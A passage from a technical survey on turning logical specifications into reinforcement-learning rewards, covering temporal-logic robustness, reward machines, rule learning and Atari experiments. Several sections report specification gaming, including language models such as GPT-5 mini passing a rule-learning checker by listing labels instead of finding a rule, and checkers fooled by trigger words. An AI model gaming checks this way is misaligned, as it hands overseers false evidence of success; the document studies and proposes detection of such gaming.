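Another way to guide learning is to measure how close a formula is to being true. *Signal temporal logic* applies temporal operators to real-valued measurements and gives each formula a *robustness*, which is positive when the formula is true and negative when it is false. The condition "speed > 25" has a robustness of speed − 25. "And" takes the minimum robustness of its parts, and "or" the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" the maximum. The cart's region A runs from −0.7 to −0.5, so its robustness at position x is the smaller of x + 0.7 and −0.5 − x, which peaks at 0.1 in the middle.

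Fuzzy logic instead uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and "and" can be computed as the minimum or the product of those degrees. A designer can also add them. The choice determines which compromise the agent learns when it can't satisfy every condition. In the table, a stack of blocks should be centred, upright and still. Bold marks the best score in each of the last three columns.

| Outcome | Centred | Upright | Still | Minimum | Product | Sum |
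|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.216 | 1.8 |
| Uneven | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.315** | 2.1 |
| One weak condition | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | **2.3** |
| One condition abandoned | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The sum is the easiest of the three to game, since it ranks a stack that fails one condition completely above a stack that is mediocre on all three. The minimum prevents this, but it gives the agent no credit for improving anything except the worst condition. The product gives some credit for every improvement as long as no condition is at zero, but the credit can be tiny, since three conditions at 0.1 give a product of 0.001.

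Using the degree of truth as the reward at every step creates a new exploit. A robot that holds a block where on(a, b) is 0.9 true earns 0.9 per step, or 18 in total with a discount factor of 0.95. If finishing earns 1 and ends the episode, the robot will hover forever. Using the degree of truth as the potential Φ avoids this, because hovering then earns no more than any other behavior that never finishes the task.

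Robustness also has no natural upper limit. An agent rewarded with speed − 25 gains by driving at 40 instead of 30, although "speed > 25" is equally true at both speeds. The designer has turned the formula back into the kind of numeric score it was supposed to replace. Robustness depends on units too. If a designer requires both "speed > 25" and "lane position > 0.6", a car at speed 27 and position 0.7 has margins of 2 and 0.1. The minimum is the lane margin here only because of the scales on which the simulator measures speed and position.

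Gómez Ruiz and colleagues avoid much of this by using robustness mainly to trigger events. When a formula's robustness crosses a threshold, the reward machine changes state, and the rewards it gives are fixed numbers that someone still has to choose. In their highway simulation, where a car should avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane, changing one penalty changed how often the trained car satisfied the right-lane formula. They also wrote formulas covering 100 steps that they used only to evaluate the car, such as one requiring 15 successive steps at high speed. Such tests can reveal gaming that doesn't show up in the reward.

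### Tasks that need memory

Some tasks can't be correctly converted into numbers unless the reward can depend on the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It shows that no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position.

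A smaller example has two states with two actions each. The designer accepts exactly two policies: action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, so taking action 1 in both states is also optimal, although the designer rejects it.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, no suitable reward existed for some of the sets in nearly every setting they tried. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who reuses one relational reward on many different tables therefore has no guarantee that one set of numbers will work on all of them.

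Abel and colleagues excluded rewards that depend on history, so these results don't apply to reward machines. A reward machine with one state for each direction can record the agent's first move and end the episode without reward if the agent changes direction.

### Formulas about an endless future

Temporal logic can also describe tasks that never end, such as "visit the charging point infinitely often and never enter the stairwell". *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly state continuing tasks this way. Converting such formulas into rewards has proved difficult.

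In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues published an early method that turns the formula into a *Rabin automaton*, which has one or more pairs of transition sets, each made up of a good set and a bad set. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. The method picks a pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones.

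Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) published two counterexamples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid and should settle in either neighbouring cell without ever entering the opposite corner. The action "go" moves it along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise, while "rest" leaves it where it is. Going once and then resting always satisfies the formula. However, each pair in the automaton covers only one of the two resting places. A robot rewarded for resting in one will leave the other if it lands there, and may then enter the forbidden corner. With p = 0.5, it satisfies the formula only two-thirds of the time.

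In the second counterexample, one policy is certain to take a good transition every ten steps, while another has an even chance of taking one at every step or never taking one at all. The first always satisfies "infinitely often" and averages 0.1 good transitions per step. The second satisfies it with probability 0.5 and averages 0.5 per step. An agent that maximises the average will therefore choose the second policy, even though the first is more likely to satisfy the formula.

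Hahn and colleagues repaired the method with a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*, which has good transitions but no bad ones. After each good transition, the agent has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of moving to a final state, where it receives the reward. An agent that keeps taking good transitions, however rarely, is certain to reach that state eventually. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses this type of automaton because of difficulties with the alternatives.

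The value of ζ has to be close to 1. Suppose a dead end offers 20 good transitions and then no more. With ζ = 0.9, the agent has an 88% chance of being rewarded for entering it, while with ζ = 0.999 the chance is only 2%. But a high ζ also delays the reward, so training needs long episodes, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020). *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) finds the same pattern in other methods of this kind, which become exact only as their parameters approach a limit they can never reach.

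Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the safe value of ζ depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. They also prove that discounting can distort even a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal". Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. A route that always succeeds but takes 50 steps has an expected return of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. A shortcut that succeeds immediately 10% of the time, and otherwise never, has an expected return of 0.1. The agent takes the shortcut, although the slow route is ten times as likely to satisfy the formula. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 fixes this case but not one where the slow route takes 300 steps. Alur and colleagues describe an environment in which every discounted reward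 machine fails for some transition probabilities.

Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward solves this problem. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent reaches the goal, the average is 1 however long the agent took to get there. But Alur and colleagues showed that no reward machine that reads only the ground atoms works for "infinitely often" in every environment. They left open whether a machine designed for a specific environment could do better.

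*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that a machine can translate every formula of linear temporal logic into rewards, such that a policy with the highest long-run average reward is also optimal for the formula. Building the machine requires knowing the environment's states and actions but not its transition probabilities. The machine also needs memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. Any memoryless reward gives the same long-run average to a car that never leaves home as to one that makes the trip and then stays home for good. A machine that counts visits can distinguish them by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

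Even a correct translation doesn't determine how much training is enough. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples that does not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. It proves that this is possible only if the formula's truth can always be decided within some fixed number of steps.

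Yang and colleagues base their argument on an example with two buttons and a door. Each press of one button has a probability p of opening the door, and each press of the other has the same probability of jamming it for good. Otherwise nothing happens. The formula to satisfy is "eventually the door is open". Until something happens, the robot can only guess which button is which. To choose correctly with 90% confidence, it needs at least about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses is guaranteed to be enough. They also tested several published algorithms, which needed more samples as p fell.

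Formulas of the form "always stay safe" have the same weakness. An action that is safe with probability 0.999 per step looks almost the same in the data as a perfectly safe one, but it is certain to fail eventually if repeated forever. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can give this type of guarantee for safety formulas.

### What a deadline changes

Most of these limits disappear if the task has a fixed number of steps, as many robot tasks do. The designer can then drop discounting and give a reward of 1 at the end if the formula came true. The expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so it is 1 for the certain 50-step route and 0.1 for the shortcut. Small errors about the environment also matter less. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, the robot stays safe for 100 steps about 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues proved that the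 learning guarantee is available for every formula of this kind.

The designer has to drop the discount as well as set the deadline. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues limited episodes on the cart to 500 steps but trained with a discount factor of 0.99, as is common. At that rate, a reward at step 500 is worth 0.7% of an immediate one, so an agent can still prefer a risky plan that might succeed early to one that is certain to succeed later.

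A deadline does not help with tasks that need memory, such as moving in one direction, and it does not stop loops. If a robot earns 1 for each stacking, it can still earn 50 in 100 undiscounted steps by alternately stacking and unstacking. The deadline also changes the task from "eventually the tower stands for good" to "the tower stands at step 100", so the robot is not rewarded for building a tower that lasts past step 100.

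## Learning the rule from examples

Some designers can recognise success but can't write a correct formula for it. They can instead label examples and let a program search for a logical rule that fits the labels, which is called inductive logic programming (ILP). An agent can game a learned rule that fits every example but differs from what the designer meant. The program searching for the rule can also game its task if it is a trained model rewarded for any output with the right labels.

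### Background facts, examples and a search

The standard illustration is a puzzle by the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski in which some trains go east and others go west. In this small version, each train has one car.

| Train | Colour of car | Length | Wall | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | Red | Short | Full | East |
| train1 | Red | Long | Railing | East |
| train2 | Blue | Short | Railing | West |
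| train3 | Green | Long | Full | West |

The input to an ILP system starts with background facts B, such as has_car(train0, car0) and red(car0). The positive examples E⁺ are eastbound(train0) and eastbound(train1), and the negative examples E⁻ are the same atom for the other two trains. The designer also fixes a *hypothesis space*, the set of rules that the system may consider. One of them is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car":

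$$\text{eastbound}(T)\leftarrow \text{has\_car}(T,C)\wedge \text{red}(C).$$

A hypothesis H solves the problem if, with ⊨ for "logically implies",

$$B\cup H\models e\;\text{ for every } e\in E^+\quad\text{and}\quad B\cup H\not\models e\;\text{ for every } e\in E^-.$$

Under the closed-world assumption, any train that the rule does not make eastbound counts as westbound.

*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2022) explains how the ILP system Popper searches for rules. Popper tries small rules before large ones and uses each failure to rule out others. Suppose it tries "has a short car". This rule covers train2, which goes west. Adding alternatives to a rule never makes it cover fewer trains, so Popper discards every rule that only adds alternatives to this one. The rule also misses train1, which goes east. Adding conditions never makes a rule cover more trains, so Popper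 also discards every rule that only adds conditions to it. It soon reaches "has a red car", which fits all four examples.

Other rules also fit the examples, such as "has a car that is neither blue nor green" and "has a car that is either short with a full wall or long with a railing". A new train whose only car is white, short and full-walled goes west under the red-car rule but east under these two.

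ILP systems usually choose between such rules by size. *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) selects the rule with the fewest errors on the examples and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest *literals*, which are atoms or negated atoms. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes adding the number of errors to the number of literals and choosing the rule with the lowest score, so a rule with one more error but two fewer literals wins. The red-car rule is the shortest of the three, with three literals including its conclusion.

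### Learning a reward machine from traces

Ardon and colleagues learn FORM's first-order reward machines through the same kind of search, using an ILP system called ILASP. Their examples are *traces*, which record what the agent observed during each attempt. The environment labels a trace as a *goal trace* if the agent completed the task and as *incomplete* otherwise. ILASP searches for a machine that reaches its accepting state on every goal trace and on no incomplete one.

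Learning starts with a machine that has no edges, and the agent acts at random until it completes the task. ILASP then learns a machine, which is probably wrong. The agent trains with this machine until it finds a counterexample, which is either a goal trace that the machine does not accept or an incomplete trace that it accepts. ILASP adds the counterexample to its examples and searches again. On the task of visiting both yellow checkpoints and then the goal, ILASP had found the right machine by the third round of policy training. An earlier theorem guarantees that a finite number of counterexamples is enough if the right machine is in the hypothesis space.

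The hypothesis space is a list of small rules, and each machine is a selection from that list. Let |U| be the number of states, including an accepting and a rejecting one, k the largest number of parallel edges between two states, and |P| the number of facts that the labelling function can report. For a propositional machine, the list contains

$$(|U|-2)(|U|-1)\,k\,(1+2|P|)$$

rules. Each possible edge contributes one rule that creates it and two for every fact, which the edge can require to be true or false. FORM adds four more per edge for each predicate, since an edge can also require "some", "all" or the negation of either.

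FORM's list is therefore longer for a fixed number of states, but FORM needs far fewer states. The table gives the formulas' results for the task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal", in a grid with six colours and two checkpoints of every colour except yellow.

| Yellow checkpoints | Rules in the propositional list | Rules in FORM's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,620 | 612 |
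| 6 | 300,300 | 708 |

Each extra rule doubles the number of possible selections, which helps to explain why the propositional learner timed out on the longest task.

FORM's list still includes conditions on individual objects, such as yellow(1). Some tasks need these conditions, such as "visit any green checkpoint except number 12", but they also allow ILASP to learn a machine that names one object where the designer meant a whole class. Suppose checkpoints 0 and 1 are yellow, the designer wants the agent to visit every yellow checkpoint and then the goal, and ILASP has three traces.

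| Observations in order | Label |
|---|---|
| yellow(0), yellow(1), goal | Goal trace |
| yellow(0), goal | Incomplete |
| goal | Incomplete |

The middle trace rules out "any yellow checkpoint, then the goal". Three other machines fit all the traces, but they give different rewards for later behaviour.

| Later behaviour | "All yellow, then goal" | "Checkpoint 1, then goal" | "0, then 1, then goal" |
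|---|---|---|---|
| Visits 1, then the goal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Visits 1, then 0, then the goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visits 0, then 1, then the goal, when checkpoint 2 is also known to be yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A preference for small machines does not help ILASP choose between "all yellow, then goal" and "checkpoint 1, then goal", because both have the same number of edges and conditions. If ILASP returns the second machine, the agent will learn to skip checkpoint 0 and still collect the full reward. In FORM, the environment then labels the new trace incomplete, which gives ILASP the counterexample it needs to correct the machine. This correction does not happen if a designer reuses the finished machine in a new grid where nobody labels the traces.

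### Traces with errors in them

FORM requires the machine to fit every trace, so a single sensor error can rule out the correct machine. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, relaxed this requirement in the first version of Prob-IRM, the method for noisy sensors described earlier. Converting a trace to its most likely version would throw away the probability attached to each fact, so they draw random samples of the trace instead. If the sensor gives a 90% chance that the robot reached the coffee machine at step 2, about nine samples in ten include that event. Every sample becomes an example with a *penalty*, and ILASP minimises

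$$\text{length of the machine}+\text{penalties of the examples it contradicts}.$$

Suppose each example has a penalty of 1. A machine of length 6 that contradicts three examples scores 6 + 3 = 9, while a machine of length 11 that fits them all scores 11, so ILASP returns the shorter one. This is the right choice if the three examples were sensor errors, but if they were the only records of the robot stepping on a decoration, ILASP has dropped a condition that the designer wanted. Parać and colleagues reduce this risk by giving more weight to rare outcomes. An agent that exploits the missing condition also produces more contradicting traces, whose penalties add up until a longer machine has the lower score. As in FORM, this correction depends on a reliable verdict on each episode.

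In the 2024 experiments, agents on the coffee task did about as well as agents with a hand-written machine, even when a positive reading from the coffee sensor had only a 50% chance of being right. When all three relevant sensors were noisy, the method was reliable only if that chance was at least about 75% for each sensor. At 50%, training did not finish within a day. Agents had more trouble with harder tasks, as they did in the later experiments.

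### A list of labels in place of a rule

Unlike ILASP, which can only choose from its hypothesis space, a language model can output anything. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that generates train puzzles for language models. The system picks a hidden rule, then creates random trains and uses the rule to label each one eastbound or westbound until it has enough of both. An optional setting pairs each eastbound train with a westbound one that differs only in the attributes the rule mentions, which eliminates many rules that would otherwise fit the examples by accident.

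Their benchmark, SLR-Bench, has about 19,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. The model is prompted to write the shortest correct rule it can in Prolog, a programming language made up of logical rules. A program then runs the model's answer on the same trains as in the prompt. This is an *extensional check*, meaning it tests only whether the answer gives the right labels on the listed examples, so it does not measure the answer's length. Helff and colleagues offered the check's output both as a test score and as a reward for reinforcement learning.

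The following year, some of the same researchers found that models were passing this check without finding a rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini answers one task by listing the eastbound trains:

$$\text{eastbound}(\text{train0}).\quad \text{eastbound}(\text{train1}).\quad\dots\quad \text{eastbound}(\text{train9}).$$

Every label is correct, so the check accepts the list. Applied to any new train, however, the list would always give "westbound".

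GPT-5 gave a less obvious version on another task. Its answer was written as a rule, "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or …, or car10_1". Each car belongs to one train, so naming a car identifies its train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the model to conceal what it was doing. A simpler explanation is that the SLR-Bench prompt asks for a rule with a body, and the longer answer has one.

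Either answer is specification gaming if it earns a reward, because the researchers wanted a pattern but checked only the labels. Each answer, like a propositional reward, has a separate statement for each object instead of the variable the designer wanted.

### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues detect such answers by running every answer a second time on a renamed copy of the task. In the copy, train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1 and so on, but attributes such as "red" and "short" stay the same. An answer that passes on the original trains and fails on the renamed ones is a *shortcut*. The red-car rule gives the same result both times, but the list fails on the copy because no train there is called train0. They call the second run *isomorphic verification* because the two tasks have the same structure. It requires only the model's output, so it works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

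Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, with 250 tasks in each of four tiers of five levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts and the share of hard tasks that each model solved with an answer that remained correct after renaming. RLVR is training with rewards from an automatic checker. The researchers had to presume whether OpenAI had used it for its models.

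| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
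| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

(For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the text of the paper gives 84 shortcuts, one more than its counts by tier add up to.)

Ranking the models by the extensional check would have put GPT-5 nano above GPT-5. GPT-5 nano passed the check on about 77% of the hard tasks and GPT-5 on about 50%, although GPT-5 found a real rule far more often.

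None of the eight models without RLVR took a shortcut, even though most of them solved almost no hard tasks, so failing at the task is not enough to make a model list labels. RLVR is not enough either, because two of the OLMo models had it and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training than OLMo-3 32B, took 13 shortcuts. That is a small number, but those two models are otherwise alike, whereas the GPT-5 models differ from the older ones in many ways besides RLVR.

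GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts and more real solutions when it used more reasoning effort. On hard tasks, shortcuts made up about a quarter of its passing answers at medium effort and about a third at high effort.

The best evidence on cause comes from a training experiment. Helff and colleagues started with Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained with RLVR. They trained two copies on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the extensional check and the other by the isomorphic check. They then scored both copies with both checks, with a maximum reward of 10.

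With the extensional check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. With the isomorphic check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had one run per check, on one model and one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward.

The repair depends on the answer being a logical formula, because a program can rename the objects and run the formula again. There is no obvious way to do the same for a policy that moves a robot arm. This supports the view that stating things in logic makes loopholes easier to find, though the loophole was in a check that many people would have considered exact.

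*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) renames the predicates instead of the objects. A model might solve a task about family relations because it recognises a word like "grandparent", and replacing the word with a meaningless one tests for this. The system pairs a language model with a Prolog checker and lets the model revise its answer after each failure. With each of three newer models, including GPT 5.4 Pro, it solved all 30 tasks in a standard inductive logic programming collection, usually in one or two attempts.

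### What survives renaming

Renaming objects cannot change whether a formula is true unless the formula names some of them. Any answer without object names that passes the extensional check will therefore pass the isomorphic one too. That includes answers that have nothing to do with the pattern. For the four trains in the first table, a model could describe each eastbound train in full:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{eastbound}(T)&\leftarrow \text{has\_car}(T,C)\wedge\text{red}(C)\wedge\text{short}(C)\wedge\text{full}(C)\\ \text{eastbound}(T)&\leftarrow \text{has\_car}(T,C)\wedge\text{red}(C)\wedge\text{long}(C)\wedge\text{railing}(C)\end{aligned}$$

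This answer labels all four trains correctly, even if they are renamed. But it is still a list of the eastbound trains, with descriptions in place of names, and it fails on a new train with a short red car and a railing.

Such lists are usually available, because a full description identifies a train almost as well as its name does. With five colours, two lengths and two kinds of wall, there are 20 kinds of car and 8,000 possible three-car trains, counting order, so two trains in the same task will rarely match.

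In the training experiment, the gap between the two scores measures reliance on names, so it can't show whether a copy learned to list full descriptions. Such a copy would satisfy both checks, and the gap would be near zero. Helff and colleagues don't report how many answers listed full descriptions. Writing out every attribute takes more work than listing names, so a model may be less likely to find this strategy, but the isomorphic check gives full reward to answers that use it.

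Testing the answer on new trains would catch it. The generator has the hidden rule, so it can label any number of new trains. The one-car example has only 20 possible trains. Four have a red car, and the list of descriptions accepts two of those, so an exhaustive test finds two errors. For longer trains, a random sample will usually expose a list but may miss a rule that is wrong only in rare cases.

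Enforcing the prompt's request for a short answer would also help. Wahlig scores a hypothesis by the number of examples it labels correctly minus its number of literals, so a longer rule scores higher only if the extra correct labels outnumber the extra literals.

| Answer | Literals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Has a red car | 3 | 17 |
| List of ten names | 10 | 10 |
| List of ten one-car descriptions | 50 | −30 |

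But if only two trains are eastbound, a list of their names has two literals, so it is shorter than the red-car rule. A length limit works best on tasks with many examples and a short hidden rule. The renaming test covers cases where a list of names is shorter than the rule.

### Where the shortest rule is wrong

A 1994 contest showed that even the shortest rule can be the wrong one. The organisers labelled 20 trains with their own rule, Theory X, and challenged people to find it or a simpler one. Turney's *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming* compared the best entries with Theory X on 100 new trains. A rule's size is the number of parts in its Prolog program, which is 19 for Theory X.

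| Entry | Size | Agreement with Theory X on new trains |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, by Bernhard Pfahringer | 16 | 80% |
| Turney's own | 19 | 90% |
| Three other entries | 19 | 50% each |

All of these rules were correct on the original 20 trains. The winner was shorter than the true rule, Theory X, but was wrong about one new train in five. Three other entries were exactly as long as Theory X but agreed with it only half the time. Preferring shorter rules would have meant choosing the winner over Theory X, and no renaming would have exposed the difference between them.

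The contest's scoring could also be gamed. In a second competition, entrants classified the 100 new trains, and the organisers would score them against the answers of any rule among the simplest quarter of entries in the first competition. Entrants could submit the same rule to both competitions. Three entries, including Turney's, used such a rule, and each got 100% when scored against itself. The organisers broke the tie by using Pfahringer's winning rule as the standard instead.

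### Which false positives a model learns to exploit

SLR-Bench's automatic checker is one of many that accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors in RLVR and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur.

Let ρ₊ be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ₋ the probability that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns ρ₊ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ₋. The advantage of being right is

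$$J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-.$$

With error rates of 20% and 10%, a right answer still earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favours right answers, but the model improves more slowly. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and the model's final accuracy fell only from about 76% to 72%. Another model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, so this tolerance varies.

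As with sensors, errors that the learner can trigger at will are worse than errors it can't. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker for arithmetic problems accepted any response containing the word "python". The model's accuracy was 85.6% with a sound checker and 0.6% with this one. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In SLR-Bench, a list of labels triggers the checker's error every time, on every task.

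Some false positives are just as consistent but do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which small models were trained to write short programs, with unit tests as the reward. One group trained on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on a stricter set of about 105 per task. Both groups had the same tasks, starting model and amount of training, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

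After 400 steps, models trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other models. On new tasks, they scored only 0.20 points lower, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than 0.75 points. About 9% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the stricter ones. Roughly half of those programs were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests. The share of false positives did not grow during training, even in a follow-up that ran for twice as long.

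Zhang also found that the models produced the same kinds of wrong output before any training. Testing 16 programs per task from the untrained model was enough to predict quite accurately which tasks would later reward wrong programs. A designer can therefore look for this kind of leak before training.

The outcomes probably differ because listing the eastbound trains works on every task, so training can reinforce it as a general strategy. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests doesn't help on the next task. Model size may also matter, since Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and Helff and colleagues' had 7 billion.

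## Atari experiments with object relations

Atari 2600 games are a standard test for reinforcement learning. An agent usually trains on the game's own score, which does not always match what a player is supposed to do. Some researchers have changed the agent's input, replacing the picture with a list of distances and speeds but keeping the score as the reward. Others have changed the reward, calculating it from relations between objects. Only experiments with a changed reward test relational rewards, although authors often credit "relations" with the benefits of both changes.

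In all of these experiments, a program called OCAtari reads the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the labelling function starts from nearly perfect data.

### An agent that watched the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can read. A fixed set of functions calculates relations between the objects on the screen, such as the vertical distance from a paddle to the ball. A small neural network learns from the score which action to take, given these relations. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of tests such as whether the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. The design is called a concept bottleneck because every decision must pass through named concepts.

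In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The decision tree showed that the agent was comparing its own paddle's height with its opponent's and largely ignoring the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle easier to follow.

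Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Scores fell to about the level of random play for both the concept-bottleneck agents and ordinary networks that learn from pixels. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles.

This was goal misgeneralization, not specification gaming, because the score was a sound reward and the agents lost points once the shortcut failed. The researchers corrected it by removing the opponent from the agent's list of objects and training new agents, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the ordinary game, agents averaged 17.2 out of 21 before the repair and 17.5 after it, so nobody could have detected the fault from the score.

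The agent still took the shortcut when it could see relations between objects. It could have used its distance from the ball, but it used its distance from the opponent instead. Expressing the inputs as relations did allow a person to find the mistake and remove it. The repair also depended on the fact that an agent can win Pong without watching its opponent.

### Rewards added to the score

In two other games, Delfosse and colleagues also changed the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents therefore tend to stay there and punch monkeys, which is specification gaming.

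The researchers describe their added reward as based on the mother's distance from the joey, but their code never uses the joey's position. It rewards the mother for moving right on some floors and left on others, with a smaller reward for moving up. This is a route written by hand for this level's layout. The guided agents completed the level in every evaluation.

The same code could be gamed on a level with ladders at both ends of a floor. Suppose the floors are 100 pixels wide and 48 pixels apart. The mother earns 100 for walking right along the bottom floor, 9.6 for climbing, and 100 for walking left along the next floor, then loses 9.6 for climbing down. She returns to her starting point with a net reward of 200. Potential-based shaping would have ruled out this loop.

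In Skiing, the player skis downhill through gates, each marked by a pair of flags. The game subtracts points for time at every step but scores the gates only at the end, so an agent can hardly tell which moves helped. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the two flags of the next gate. The agent gamed this relational reward by learning to stop between the flags, much like the robot that hovers near its goal to keep collecting a graded reward. Adding a reward for speed got the skier moving again.

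| Game | Pixels | Relations | Relations with guidance | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | Opponent and other inputs removed |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | Reward added, inputs removed |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | Reward added, inputs removed |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | Inputs removed |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | Inputs removed |

The scores are averages over three training runs. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098 and a human player −4,336. The agent scored worse than random play without guidance, but with guidance it closed 83% of the gap between random and human scores. The researchers changed the inputs and the reward together in Kangaroo and Skiing, so the table doesn't isolate the reward's contribution. As Boxing shows, a person can also remove inputs the agent needs.

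Results from Pong suggest more clearly that a reward based on a relation between objects can correct what an agent learns to look at. In a separate test, Delfosse and colleagues left the opponent visible and added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. An untrained agent then made a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230, and agents trained with the added reward did not rely on the opponent.

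### Rewards written by a language model

In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) completely replaced the game's score with a reward function written by GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now far behind the best. They gave the model a short description of a game and the code that defines its objects. The model first wrote functions for useful relations, such as whether two objects collide, then wrote a reward function that could use them, and finally rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. The agents saw only pixels, so any effect came from the reward.

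For comparison, the researchers tested a "no relations" version, which asked the model for the reward function directly, without first asking it to think about relations, and left out the rescaling step. The name is misleading, because the model still used relations such as "the ball is to the left of the enemy". The researchers measured every agent by the real game score, which was hidden from the agents trained on generated rewards.

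| Reward used in training | Freeway | Pong | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 33.8 | 17.5 | 1,132 | −23,921 |
| Generated, relations first | 32.4 | 16.4 | 672 | −28,578 |
| Generated directly | 0 | −15.8 | 243 | −30,000 |
| None (random play) | 0 | −20.7 | 68 | −17,098 |

Asking for relations first gave better results in every game, though in Skiing both versions did worse than random play. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the two versions were equivalent in Pong, but their own figures contradict this. Each program was trained three times, but with only one program per game and version, the comparison can't show how often either prompt produces a bad program.

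In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the zero result to code that failed to identify the player's chicken. The code also treats an increase in the vertical coordinate as upward movement, but the coordinate is zero at the top of the screen, so the chicken loses reward for moving up and gains it for moving down.

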